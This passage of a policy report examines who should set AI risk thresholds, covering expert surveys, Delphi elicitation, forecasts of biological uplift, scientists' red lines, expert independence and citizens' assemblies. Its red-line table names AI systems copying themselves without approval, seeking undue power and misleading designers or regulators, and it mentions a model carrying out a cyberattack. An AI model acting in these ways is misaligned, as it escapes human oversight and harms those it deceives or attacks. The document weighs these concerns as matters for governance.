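| Companies alone | -1.43 |

Having "companies alone" set thresholds got the lowest score of all 98 statements. The experts also clearly rejected the usual argument for temporary self-regulation, that companies should set thresholds until governments are ready. They were neutral on letting companies choose thresholds within limits set by governments.

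The support for panels is only a limited endorsement of experts. The survey did not offer a panel of experts alone. Its statement described a panel of governments, AI companies, academics, civil society, affected people and others, which is easy to agree with because it leaves nobody out. The statement also did not specify who would pick the members or what would happen if they disagreed, so companies could hold one seat or half the seats and the panel would still fit the description.

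Participants also rated whose input should go into thresholds. Academic and research institutions scored 1.43, civil society organisations 1.28, intergovernmental organisations 1.19, AI companies 1.12, the people most affected by the risks 1.04 and the public 0.66. Some participants worried that the public lacks the technical knowledge to give useful input. That is a good reason not to have the public design a virology test, but a much weaker reason not to ask them what risk of an epidemic they would accept. Participants rated input into thresholds as a whole, so the results can't show whether they would have ranked the public higher on decisions about acceptable risk.

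The experts agreed most strongly that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds (1.56) and that conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set (1.54). When asked who should check whether a model has crossed a threshold, they preferred accredited third parties (1.28) to state bodies (0.89) or the companies themselves (0.79).

Their answers also depended on where they worked. Participants outside the private sector gave a score of 1.33 to the idea that a company should notify an independent public body when a model crosses a capability threshold, while those inside it gave 0.5. On whether capability thresholds should follow from a limit on risk, the scores were 0.70 and -0.08, respectively. A panel's conclusions may therefore depend a good deal on how many of its members work for companies.

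Schuett and colleagues call their results "suggestive rather than authoritative". The experts were a selected group, and two-thirds of those who gave a location lived in the United States, the United Kingdom, France or Canada. Between 126 and 128 people answered the statements about who should set thresholds, and 116 finished the survey. The paper counts another 55 who did not finish, which would make 171 participants rather than the stated 166. No statement addressed whether thresholds were a good idea, and the researchers concede that the survey may have implied that they were.

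Anyone could also comment in an open consultation, but only 45 people did. The OECD launched it on behalf of the three co-chairs of an expert group, according to its *Public consultation on risk thresholds for advanced AI systems*. One co-chair, Francesca Rossi, took part, and at least four participants, including Yoshua Bengio, also answered the expert survey. The consultation therefore gives very little idea of what ordinary people think.

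### How a panel produces a number

If a chair asks ten experts around a table how dangerous a model is, the most senior may speak first and the others may follow. Methods of structured elicitation try to prevent this. The best known is the Delphi method, which *Scalable Delphi* (2026) traces to a 1963 paper by Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer. It usually works as follows:

1. Each expert privately answers the same question with a number and gives reasons.
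2. The organiser shows everyone the answers and reasons without names.
3. The experts revise their answers, often over several rounds.
4. The organiser combines the final answers.

Anonymity makes it easier for panelists to disagree with a famous colleague or abandon their first guess. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) adds that several rounds help remove disagreements that arise only because people understood a definition differently.

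Researchers on AI risk often use a variant called IDEA, for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". Each expert gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lies within the range. Thinking about the extremes first makes people less overconfident. The experts talk to one another to clear up misunderstandings and share evidence, but they don't have to agree at the end.

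Someone must still choose how to combine the experts' estimates. Some methods give more weight to experts who do well on practice questions with known answers, but even the choice between a mean and a median can change the result. Suppose five experts estimate an attacker's chance of success with a new model at 30%, 30%, 35%, 40% and 90%. The mean is 45% and the median is 35%, so if the threshold is 40%, the model crosses it by the mean but not by the median. The organiser should fix the rule before seeing the estimates, just as a company should fix its threshold before seeing the test results.

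### A trial with cybersecurity experts

*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) used the IDEA method to connect a test of hacking ability with the chance of a real attack. In its scenario, a criminal group tricks its way into a large American company by email, installs malware, and then steals data or demands a ransom. The experts estimated only the chance that the group would successfully create and install the malware. Professional forecasters had earlier put this chance at 25% if the group had no help from a language model.

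The researchers picked five exercises from Cybench, a set of hacking problems. The fastest human teams had taken between seven minutes and five and a half hours to solve them. For each exercise, the experts estimated the group's chance of success if this was the hardest one its model could solve. They had seven and a half minutes to read the material and make a first estimate, five minutes to discuss it with the other experts in their group, and two and a half to revise it. On average, they thought the models of the time would raise the chance from 25% to between 30% and 35%, and that a model that could solve the hardest exercises would raise it to between 40% and 65%.

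These estimates could be turned into a capability threshold once someone has decided how much risk to tolerate. Suppose a hundred groups a year reach this step, so 25 succeed without a model. If society will tolerate ten more successes, the threshold should be an estimated chance of 35%, which is roughly where the experts placed the best models of early 2025. If it will tolerate twenty more, the threshold rises to 45%, and a model could solve considerably harder problems before crossing it. The panel can estimate how results on the exercises relate to the chance of success, but its expertise gives it no basis for choosing between ten and twenty additional successes.

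The study was a pilot, and its numbers are uncertain. The researchers invited twenty experts. Eleven accepted, and seven answered every question. The researchers excluded responses from two people who had misread the question, and the rest disagreed widely. The study also did not set a threshold that any company has to follow.

A full risk model takes much more work. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) gives the example of a ransomware model with ten factors, each estimated at five levels of AI capability. Each expert must make 50 estimates, in at least two rounds, and the process takes weeks or months. Developers release new AI models every few months, so a panel could not repeat the exercise for each one. It could instead estimate the risk at several capability levels in advance, and an evaluator could then match each new AI model to a level.

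*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses language models as simulated experts alongside human ones. Simulated experts are much cheaper, but *Scalable Delphi* mentions an earlier study in which simulated ratings correlated only moderately with people's. Using models made by the companies under review would also partly defeat the purpose of an outside panel.

Panels could improve several existing proposals. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* tries to derive a common cyber threshold from expected harm, but it uses its own illustrative figures for attack volumes and chances of success and calls for a panel's estimates to replace them. For biological weapons, it finds too little evidence to justify a number. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* uses a less demanding design, in which one researcher makes the estimates and a panel of six specialists and five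 forecasters gives its own for comparison.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological abilities, includes an invented example of the final step. Eight biosecurity experts agree after three rounds that a score of 45% to 65% on a test is moderately concerning and a higher score is highly concerning. An outsider could easily check a company's results against these bands. But the experts had to assume some acceptable level of risk to agree on what was "highly concerning", and nobody in the example states that level.

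### How accurate are the experts?

*Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023) found only one study on the long-term accuracy of the Delphi method and warned that experts find unprecedented events especially hard to forecast. Two later exercises in biology allow a partial check of how accurate expert forecasts are.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports estimates from 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting events. The median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, or 1.5% if a model could match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. That increase of 1.2 percentage points means at least 1,200 additional expected deaths a year (0.012 × 100,000).

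Such a panel can estimate the effect of safeguards too. The median expert put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. The estimate fell to 0.4% if companies also protected their models against attempts to bypass safeguards and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders. AI companies do not control that law, so the right capability threshold for them depends partly on whether governments require this screening.

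Most participants expected models to match the top virologists only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model already did when the institute and the research group SecureBio tested it in April 2025. A regulator that relied on the forecast would have thought it had at least five years to prepare.

In another study, the experts made the opposite mistake, overestimating how many novices would succeed with language models. Active Site, a non-profit, gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks related to making a virus. All could use the internet, and some could also use language models from mid-2025. Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 77 forecasters to predict the results (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). The median forecast was that 27% of novices with language models would complete all three core tasks. The actual figure was 5.2%, compared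 with 6.6% of those with only the internet, and the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant.

The experts therefore expected high test scores too late and practical help for novices too soon. A capability threshold depends on both judgments, and there is no reason to expect the errors to cancel out. The laboratory result applies only to models from mid-2025, so it can't show that newer ones are harmless.

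The same group of forecasters disagreed widely about the danger itself. Before they learned the results, a quarter of them put the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 at 0.005% or less and a quarter put it at 1% or more, a 200-fold difference. The median of 0.3% does not show this spread. A cautious official might reasonably use the higher figure, but that would be a value judgment about which error is worse, not a finding of the panel.

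Of the 65 forecasters who answered again three months later, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 kept it and nine raised it. Their estimates also moved closer together, either because they had learned from the evidence or seen one another's answers. Parry and colleagues also asked the forecasters how the results of future trials would change their estimates. If 25% of novices succeeded with a model and only 5% without one, the median estimate of outbreak risk would rise from 0.3% to 0.7%. This is a promising use for a panel because it lets experts commit to an interpretation of a test before anyone knows the result.

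### Can a panel choose which harms count?

Saeri and colleagues ran a three-round Delphi survey in late 2025 in which 272 experts rated 24 risks from AI. The experts put the chance of catastrophe within five years above 10% for each of five risks, even if society took practical precautions: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the centralisation of power. Companies' thresholds mostly don't cover the last three. A broad panel can therefore point out harms that a company has left out.

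These probabilities should not be taken too literally. The experts gave 18 of the risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by late 2030 if no extra precautions are taken. If the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be at least about 85% (1 - 0.9^18). The risks overlap, so the implied chance is lower. The researchers also say that the figures summarise beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies.

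The definition of catastrophe also contains a value judgment the panel did not make. It includes more than 1 million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. Taken at face value, this treats one death as equal to $100,000, while American regulators usually value preventing a death at more than $10 million. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their levels may not be equivalent across kinds of harm. Whoever writes the questions can influence which harms rank highest, even if every expert answers honestly.

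### Scientists' red lines

Some expert groups have named limits directly instead of giving estimates. In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety in Beijing, including Bengio and the computer scientist Andrew Yao, agreed on five red lines. The table is based on the version that Schuett and colleagues reproduce.

| Red line | What no AI system should do | What the wording leaves open |
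|---|---|---|
| Replication or improvement | Copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance | Whether one general approval covers many later steps |
| Power seeking | Act to increase its power and influence unduly | How much is undue |
| Weapons | Substantially increase people's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the weapons conventions | How much is substantial, and compared with what |
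| Cyberattacks | Be able to carry out, on its own, attacks that cause serious financial loss or equivalent harm | How large a loss is serious |
| Deception | Consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross the other lines | How anyone would detect this |

The scientists reached agreement across the two countries with the most advanced AI industries, which no company or national regulator could do. But they used much the same vague words as the companies. For example, OpenAI's model carried out a cyberattack when it broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, but whether it crossed the red line depends on whether it could have caused a "serious" loss. Anthropic has found that Claude Opus 5.5 can significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons. If "significantly" means the same as the red line's "substantially", the model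 has arguably crossed the red line on weapons, though Anthropic could reply that its filters stop the system as a whole from giving that help.

Two months after the Beijing meeting, companies signed the Seoul commitments, which were weaker because they let a company continue past a threshold if it had adequate safeguards. The experts Schuett and colleagues surveyed later also supported the stricter approach. They gave 1.27 to the statement that a company should pause development and deployment while a model is over a red line, and 1.07 to using red lines to decide when to withdraw a model already in use.

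The Global Call for AI Red Lines followed in September 2025, during the UN General Assembly's high-level week. More than 200 prominent people signed it, including Nobel laureates and former heads of state. The Call asked governments to agree on international red lines by the end of 2026, with strong means of enforcement. It suggested examples but left the choice of lines to governments. This made it less precise than the Beijing statement, but avoided the objection that unelected scientists were deciding for everyone. It was closer to a petition than to an expert panel, since many signatories were not AI specialists.

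The "Paris call" described earlier came in November 2026, a few weeks before the deadline. It fell well short of what the signatories had asked for because it had no clear means of enforcement.

### How independent are the experts?

An outside panel is useful partly because its members can disagree with companies, governments and each other. The careers of two researchers suggest that this independence is limited.

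Markus Anderljung and Jonas Schuett co-wrote *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler and colleagues). Schuett led the 2024 survey, which took some of its definitions from that paper. Anderljung answered the survey, and its researchers thanked him for his feedback. He was also a vice-chair for the EU Code of Practice. Participants in the open consultation recommended the paper more often than any other source.

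Marta Ziosi was also a vice-chair for the Code, and she co-wrote *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie report on how California should carry out SB 53. Two of its other writers have since joined Anthropic and California's Office of Emergency Services. Dean Ball, who was on the report's advisory group, moved to OpenAI after finishing that work.

The charitable reading is that expertise is scarce, since developers published the first safety frameworks only in 2023 and few people have studied thresholds in depth. The EU would have been foolish to ignore someone who had co-written one of the main papers on the subject, and a state office that must read companies' frameworks needs staff who understand them. These researchers have also published their views, so anyone can check whether their views change when they change jobs. There is no evidence in this record that any of them altered a conclusion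 to please an employer.

On a more critical reading, the field is small and closely connected. If a paper, a survey and a code of practice all support similar ideas, their agreement is weaker evidence if some of the same people worked on all three. A researcher who might one day apply to Anthropic may also hesitate to call its thresholds reckless, even if nobody at the company asks her to soften her criticism.

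Both readings are probably correct, but the overlap matters more for some decisions than for others. If a close-knit panel overestimates how much a model helps novices, a laboratory trial can expose the mistake, but no trial can show that the panel has left out a harm its members don't care about or has tolerated too much risk.

A panel could reduce the problem by publishing its members' interests and barring them, for a year or two afterwards, from working for the companies they judged. It could also recruit more widely, although even the chair of the EU's large scientific panel co-wrote Saeri and colleagues' study. For some estimates, a panel may not need specialists. In Parry and colleagues' study, 5.2% of novices succeeded with a language model, while the median superforecaster had predicted 16% and the median virologist 40%. The groups were small, so this doesn't prove that generalists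 are better, but it is a good reason to include some people who have never worked in the field.

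## What could citizens decide, and how would they be asked?

Citizens have a good claim to decide how much risk to tolerate, although the experts whom Schuett and colleagues surveyed were lukewarm about public input into thresholds as a whole. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), which proposes a statistical method for certifying AI systems, argues that neither engineers nor companies certifying themselves should decide acceptable failure rates. It calls for structured public deliberation, which it says no major jurisdiction has undertaken.

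Poll respondents answer in a few minutes, usually with no information beyond the question. A deliberative exercise gives a smaller group evidence and time to debate before they answer. So far, pollsters have asked people about specific levels of AI risk without checking that they understood the numbers. Organizers of deliberative exercises have given participants time to understand AI but have never asked them for a number.

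### What polls have found

The University of Queensland asked 933 Australians about AI in its 2025 Survey Assessing Risks from Artificial Intelligence (SARA). Noetel (2026), one of the researchers, reports in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* that 94% expected AI systems to be at least as safe as commercial aviation. Eighty percent would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%, and a majority would support a delay of fifty years. Half would refuse a 1% risk of catastrophe even if AI solved climate change and lengthened lives by 20 years.

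Noetel also claims that AI is at least 4,000 times riskier than flying, and therefore far from what the public expects. He puts the risk of death at 1 in 30 million per flight, or about 150 deaths a year, and compares AI to five Dreamliners crashing every day. At 330 people per plane, that would be about 600,000 deaths a year, 4,000 times the number from flying.

His article doesn't show where the 600,000 comes from, but forecasts from a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute held in 2022 give nearly the same figure. The median superforecaster put the chance that AI would kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2.13%, and the chance that it would cause human extinction at 0.38%. The extinction risk amounts to about 30 million expected deaths (0.0038 × 8 billion people). The remaining 1.75% chance of a lesser catastrophe adds 14 million if such a catastrophe kills exactly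 a tenth of humanity (0.0175 × 800 million). The total of 44 million expected deaths over 75 years is about 590,000 a year.

The multiple of 4,000 depends heavily on the method of comparison. It compares total deaths, although an AI catastrophe would threaten nearly everyone and many people never fly. For one person, 600,000 deaths a year among 8 billion people is a yearly risk of about 1 in 13,000. Someone who takes ten flights a year has a 1 in 3 million risk of dying from flying that year, so AI would be about 225 times as dangerous for that person. The multiple also depends on the forecast. In Saeri and colleagues' survey, a catastrophe could mean little more than 1 million deaths. A 10% chance of that within five years is 20,000 expected deaths a year, about 130 times the toll from flying.

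The image of crashing planes also presents a small chance of an enormous disaster as a steady daily toll. The superforecasters estimate a 98% chance that AI causes no catastrophe of that size by 2100. If the forecasts are roughly right, AI is still much more dangerous than flying on all of these calculations, so Noetel's broader point holds, but the 4,000 figure is not a reliable measure of how much more dangerous it is.

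It is also doubtful that aviation-level safety is the public's real limit. At least 44% of the sample (94% + 50% - 100%) expected that level of safety but would also accept a 1% chance of catastrophe for a large enough benefit, assuming that everyone who did not refuse the 1% risk would accept it. A person can consistently hold both views, since the benefit on offer was enormous. But a regulator would set a very different threshold depending on which answer it used. The aviation standard also applies to each flight, and nobody has established what the equivalent of a flight is for a chatbot. In the OECD blog post on the Paris meeting, the discussion of such comparisons is headed "Beware the analogy".

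### Wording and small probabilities

With 933 respondents, random sampling error is about 3 percentage points, but the wording of a question can matter much more. In January 2026, a polling company surveyed 2,010 Australians for a charity, with a margin of error of 2.2 points (Minderoo Foundation, *AI attitudes report February 2026*, 2026). The most popular answer was a balanced approach to regulation, but when the pollsters removed that option, 69% chose strict rules (Calabrese, *Australians support AI innovation, but safety must come first*, 2026). In SARA, which also used a forced choice, 74% of Australians worried about too little regulation and 26% about too much.

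Support for slowing AI down varies in the same way. In a poll by Resolve Political Monitor, 31% of Australians thought AI development should slow down and 10% supported a pause, according to VOV's *Người dân Australia gia tăng lo ngại về AI*. Together, these are about half of the 80% who supported a ten-year delay in SARA. One likely reason is that SARA respondents were told the delay would make a catastrophe ten times less likely. In the Resolve poll, 81% still wanted Australia to regulate AI, so the two polls differ much less on the direction of policy than on how far it should go.

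People may also struggle with small probabilities. In an earlier round of SARA, about one in three Australians thought it at least "moderately likely" that AI would cause human extinction within 50 years, according to *Australians are concerned about AI risks*. Some may have meant 30% and others 2%. The majority support for both a ten-year and a fifty-year delay is similarly hard to interpret. People may have carefully judged that avoiding a 4.5% chance of catastrophe was worth either delay, or they may have noticed that the risk would fall and paid little attention to the numbers.

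A pollster could test whether people's answers depend on the size of the risk by telling half the sample that a delay would cut it from 5% to 0.5%, and the other half that the delay would cut it from 0.05% to 0.005%. If both halves gave the same answers, nobody should use the results to set a limit.

The EU's aviation regulator plans to poll the public about five uses of AI, including automatic drone landings and air traffic planning, and about how much control humans should keep. The answers will inform its guidance but will not decide which systems it authorises, according to money.ro's Romanian report *Putem avea încredere în zborurile de pasageri asistate de inteligența artificială?*.

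### What deliberative exercises on AI have asked

In a citizens' assembly, organisers choose members by lot to mirror the population, give them balanced evidence, guide their discussions and help them write recommendations. A government or other sponsor should then respond to them. The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes an assembly that a Swiss technical university held with the University of Geneva in November 2025.

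The organisers wrote to 7,000 randomly chosen people in French-speaking Switzerland. Of these, 734 answered a questionnaire and 177 were willing and able to attend for four days. These volunteers were more likely than other respondents to have a degree and less likely to be on the political right. The organisers therefore chose 40 of the volunteers by weighted lottery, adjusting each person's chance of selection to make the group more like the population. This partly worked, though a lottery can't correct for differences that nobody measured, such as a strong interest in AI.

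On the first weekend, the members agreed on rules for discussion, questioned experts and two members of parliament, and voted on which issues mattered most. On the second, they narrowed these to five and drafted 20 proposals, while staff edited the text on a large screen. The proposals included a federal AI office, an independent body to audit good practice, a task force on cybercrime and a tax on AI providers that cause lasting job losses. The members also wanted to limit AI's ability to make decisions on its own. This resembles a red line, but they didn't specify which decisions or how much autonomy. The organisers hoped the proposals would inform politicians, but no authority had promised to reply.

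In an earlier exercise for the Collective Intelligence Project's *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023), 1,000 Americans spent two weeks in June 2023 comparing pairs of statements about how to make AI safe. OpenAI had agreed to consider and respond to the results. The top statement warned against relying too much on systems that people don't understand, and participants generally ranked good oversight above dealing with any single risk. Only six of them discussed the results with OpenAI, so for most people this was closer to a poll than to an assembly.

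Stanford's forum on AI agents, systems that plan and act for their users, involved more discussion. In November 2025, 503 people in the United States and India read briefing materials, questioned experts and talked in small groups online. Meta and Microsoft were among the companies that took part. *People Shaping AI*, from Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, reports that participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of medical and financial ones, but became more open to these if, for example, the agent had to ask before completing an action. In Tech Policy Press' *Let the Public Govern AI*, an organiser of hundreds of such forums writes that deliberation certainly leaves people better informed. He has an interest in promoting the method, but people probably do learn something from several hours of evidence.

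Nobody asked the participants in these exercises to set a capability threshold or a level of tolerated risk, and none of them did. The Stanford participants came closest, because they attached a safeguard to a type of task, but they were discussing how people should use agents, not when a developer must halt. The results therefore don't show whether citizens can set a limit.

### The Cambridge review board

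The best evidence that ordinary citizens can judge a dangerous technology comes from Cambridge, Massachusetts. In 1976 Harvard wanted to build a laboratory for recombinant DNA research, in which scientists transfer genes between organisms. Some biologists feared that altered bacteria might escape and cause disease. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, held public hearings, and in July the city council asked Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to suspend the riskier experiments for three months. The council later extended the pause.

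The city manager appointed eight residents to the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board. They included a former mayor who ran a heating-oil business, a physician, a structural engineer, a nun who worked in a hospital and a university teacher of environmental policy. None of them did recombinant DNA research. They had to decide whether this research would endanger people in Cambridge if the universities followed new guidelines from the National Institutes of Health, a federal research agency.

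The guidelines assigned experiments to four levels of physical containment according to their danger, much as a safety framework matches safeguards to capabilities. The board met for several months, heard roughly 100 hours of evidence and discussion, and held a mock trial in which scientists argued for and against the research.

In January 1977 the board unanimously recommended allowing the research, with more precautions than the federal guidelines required. It wanted safety training, a community representative on each university's safety committee, checks on whether organisms escaped or survived, and a city committee to oversee the work. It also wrote that decisions about dangerous research "must not be adjudicated within the inner circles of the scientific establishment". The council turned the recommendations into law in February, about seven months after the pause began.

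Scientists later concluded that most of this research was much safer than they had feared, and the federal agency relaxed its guidelines. Some of the board's precautions were therefore probably unnecessary, but no one could have been sure of that in 1976. The research still went ahead, and the law did not drive the industry away. Cambridge became one of the world's leading centres of biotechnology.

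The board shows that people without specialist training can question experts, understand a technical dispute and reach a decision that is neither a ban nor unconditional approval. It is weaker evidence that they could set a threshold from scratch, because scientists had already written the containment levels and the board never had to say how many infections it would tolerate. Its members were also not chosen by lot, and most of the danger seemed local. Most importantly, the council could make the recommendations binding.

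### Which tasks suit an assembly?

A 2026 proposal would give citizens' assemblies three tasks in AI governance but leave the diagnosis of technical incidents to specialists. The table shows how the proposal would apply to a threshold on AI help with pathogens.

| Task | When | What the assembly would do |
|---|---|---|
| State values and tolerated risk | In advance | Say how many further attacks it would tolerate, and for what benefits |
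| Limit emergency action | In advance | Say what evidence officials need to take a model offline, and for how long |
| Diagnose an incident | During it | Nothing; specialists would establish what the model did |
| Review conduct | Afterwards | Judge whether the company and officials kept to the agreed values and limits |

An assembly could hear what a more capable model might do for vaccine research, then say how many additional attacks per century it would tolerate. Specialists would work out the capability threshold from that answer, as in the earlier example of ten groups trying to release a pathogen, so members would not have to define "meaningful uplift" or choose a test.

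The members would probably disagree, so the organisers would need a rule for combining their answers, such as taking the median. Even a perfectly random group of 40 has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points, so a vote of 22 to 18 would be very weak evidence of what most of the population would choose after the same discussion. Several assemblies could consider the question separately, and a legislature could rely on their answers with more confidence if they were close.

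Setting emergency limits in advance would also have helped in June 2026, when the Commerce Department's letter led Anthropic to take two models offline although there was no published standard. An assembly could have required officials to give written reasons within a week, for example, or allowed only Congress to extend a shutdown beyond a month, and officials could still have acted that evening.

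### Five objections

The most common objection is that citizens lack technical competence. This is a good reason not to have them write a virology test, but the citizens on the Cambridge board coped with a subject just as unfamiliar. Members' grasp of small probabilities is a greater worry than their grasp of biology. Organisers could express these probabilities as numbers of attacks per century, compare them with familiar risks, and check that members' answers change when the numbers do. Experts make mistakes with probabilities too, as their forecasts of how many novices would succeed in the laboratory showed.

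Another objection is that a proper discussion would reveal dangerous information. Members can decide how many further biological attacks or attacks on hospitals they would tolerate without seeing a pathogen's recipe or the NSA's intercepted messages. Reviewing an incident is harder, because the details that show whether a company was careless may also help an attacker. Investigators with security clearance could examine the full evidence and write a summary, but the assembly would then have to trust them, much as the public has had to trust METR's account of Anthropic's redacted evidence.

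Assemblies are also slow. France's Citizens' Convention on Climate, in which 150 people discussed how to cut emissions fairly, met over about nine months from 2019 to 2020. Developers can release several models in that time, so an assembly couldn't consider each one. But the level of risk that people will tolerate changes much more slowly than models' capabilities, so an assembly every few years might be enough, with an earlier one if the benefits or dangers changed sharply.

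Whoever convenes an assembly has a great deal of influence over it. The Collective Intelligence Project wrote 92 of the 136 statements in its exercise and removed statements it could not act on. One of these said that humanity should not be "dabbling in AI AT ALL", so people who wanted a complete halt couldn't vote for it. Participants still had some influence. They wrote the five highest-ranked statements, and they mostly cared about governance, although the organisers had designed the exercise around tests of models.

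At the Swiss assembly, a professor from the EPFL AI Center gave the introductory talk and spoke again the next day. The members later asked for lasting public funding for AI research and named EPFL as an example of where it should go. They rated the EPFL team's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, and Swiss people already trusted universities more than companies, so the request doesn't show that the organisers steered them. But it would be safer for a body that could not gain from the recommendations to choose the speakers. In an assembly on a capability threshold, a committee that included both developers and their critics could agree on the evidence, and members could call their own witnesses. The members' options should include not building the model.

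The most serious objection is that those in power will ignore the result. In its reply to the American exercise, OpenAI agreed that overreliance needed more evaluation and listed work already under way, but it named no decision it would change. President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass on the French convention's proposals "without filter", but he rejected some and his government weakened others. The members later gave the government's response an average of 3.3 out of 10. An assembly without any influence may be worse than none, because it gives a company or government the appearance of public consent.

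But making the recommendations automatically binding would raise Estlund's question again, because nobody elected the 40 people chosen by lottery. A legislature could instead promise to vote on the assembly's limit by a fixed date and publish its reasons if it chose another. Voters could then see who had rejected the limit and why. Ireland's government made a similar promise when it agreed to respond within four months to each report from a constitutional convention that met from 2012 to 2014.

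### Which public, if the harm is global?

Cambridge could ask its residents because they lived beside the laboratories. A pandemic could reach anyone, so under the all-affected principle nearly everyone should have a say. The Collective Intelligence Project recommends convening the public most relevant to each question, and says global institutions should do this for global agreements. This works well for a city's use of AI in public services but is less helpful for a pathogen threshold, because the relevant public is the whole world, but the governments with power over the leading developers are national.

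A national citizens' assembly would at least have someone to report to. An American one could advise Congress, which can bind Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but it would exclude about 96% of the people at risk. An EU-wide assembly could advise the institutions that enforce the AI Act, but it would exclude only a slightly smaller share.

At the other extreme, organisers could draw members from the whole world. The Global Assembly of 2021 did this for climate change, with 100 members from 49 countries who met online with interpreters. If seats follow population, each of 100 members represents about 80 million people, so India and China get about 18 seats each and the United States gets four. A global assembly comes much closer to the all-affected principle than any national body does. But the Global Assembly had no government of its own to act on its declaration, and a global assembly on AI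 would have none either. Some members would come from countries where criticising the government is dangerous, so they might need anonymity to speak freely.

Between these extremes, several countries could each hold an assembly on the same question with the same evidence, as the Stanford forum did on a small scale with the United States and India. In 2009, about 4,000 people in 38 countries took part in World Wide Views on Global Warming, a set of coordinated discussions of climate policy. Each assembly can work in its own language and report to a government that has some power to act. The assemblies would also show whether people in poorer countries, who may have more to gain from cheap medical advice and more to lose from a weak health system, would choose a different limit.

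If countries' limits differed, their governments would still have to negotiate how to reconcile them. Suppose three countries would tolerate one additional pathogen attack every 100, 300 and 1,000 years respectively. If each country's limit governs only the models released there, the most lenient country largely determines everyone's risk, because pathogens cross borders. Adopting the strictest limit everywhere would let one country deny the others a model they wanted. Adopting the middle limit would expose the most cautious country to more than three times the risk it had accepted. In negotiating, each government would at least know what risk its own citizens had been willing to accept.

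## Could the decisions be divided, and who would take which?

Public bodies could set the tolerated level of risk, and developers, who know their models best, could derive capability thresholds from it under supervision. For example, a legislature might set a limit on the risk of pathogen attacks after hearing from a citizens' assembly, and developers would then work out which model capabilities would push the risk above that limit. Koessler and colleagues argued for this kind of division in 2024.

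### The case for a regulator's risk threshold

A company that releases a model accepts some added risk on other people's behalf, even if it has never written down a limit. In an example from Koessler and colleagues, a release might add 0.01% to the chance that someone acquires a biological weapon.

They recommend that companies state risk thresholds now, use them to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding whether to train or release a model. Ideally, regulators would define the risk thresholds, because they have "more legitimacy and better incentives" than companies, which do not bear most of the harm.

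The legitimacy argument is stronger than the incentives argument, because regulators can have bad incentives too. The public blames them for disasters they allowed but seldom for cures they delayed, so they may be too strict, and an agency like the NSA may want the models for itself. But a government can give the job to an agency that doesn't use the models, and a legislature can overrule that agency. A company's financial stake in its own product is much harder to remove.

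A risk threshold also has practical advantages, whoever sets it. It puts different dangers on the same scale. A company that sets its cyber and biological thresholds separately might, without noticing, tolerate a hundred times more expected deaths from one than from the other. Setting the risk threshold in advance, as with the EU Code's tiers, also makes it harder for a company to excuse a bad result afterwards. And if a regulator limits only the risk, companies are free to find cheaper or better safeguards.

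*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) similarly concludes that regulators should in principle set the tolerated risk "through democratically legitimate processes", and that until they do, developers should state their own and consult the public. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* cites a survey in which 51% to 78% of AI experts wanted third parties to set thresholds for intolerable risk. This supports taking the decision away from companies more clearly than it supports this division. The experts whom Schuett and colleagues surveyed were neutral on letting companies choose thresholds within limits set by governments.

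Koessler and colleagues argue that estimates of AI risk are so unreliable that a risk threshold should inform decisions without determining them. If an estimate exceeded the limit, for example, the company might have to notify its board or the regulator, or run further tests, instead of halting automatically. A company might also keep a capability threshold that seemed too lax, because the capability was very useful or because it had good reasons to distrust the estimate. If the company alone decided when to make such exceptions, they could undo much of the risk threshold's benefit. A regulator could prevent this by requiring the company to ask permission.

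### How other regulators chose their numbers

The American aviation standard of one in a billion per flight-hour looks like a precise statement of what passengers will accept, but its origins were much rougher. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration, traces it to British officials who certified Concorde in the 1960s. They reasoned as follows:

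1. Severe accidents happen about once in a million flight-hours.
2. Faults in the design of aircraft systems cause about a tenth of them, so all such faults together should cause fewer than one in 10 million flight-hours.
3. It is impractical to add up the risk from every fault, so assume that an aircraft has at most 100 possible failures that would be catastrophic.
4. Divide the allowance equally. Each failure gets 10^-7 ÷ 100 = 10^-9, or one in a billion.

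The FAA adopted the approach in 1982 and has kept the figure because aircraft designed this way have proved acceptably safe. It does not treat the number as a goal for the accident rate. Meeting the number provides "some, but not necessarily sufficient, evidence" of compliance, and the calculation is not persuasive if experience shows that the failure can happen. The rule itself is written in words, not numbers, and requires a catastrophic failure to be "extremely improbable", meaning that nobody expects it during the working life of all aircraft of that type. Aviation regulators, who have far better data than exists for AI, therefore also use a number to inform the decision but not to settle it.

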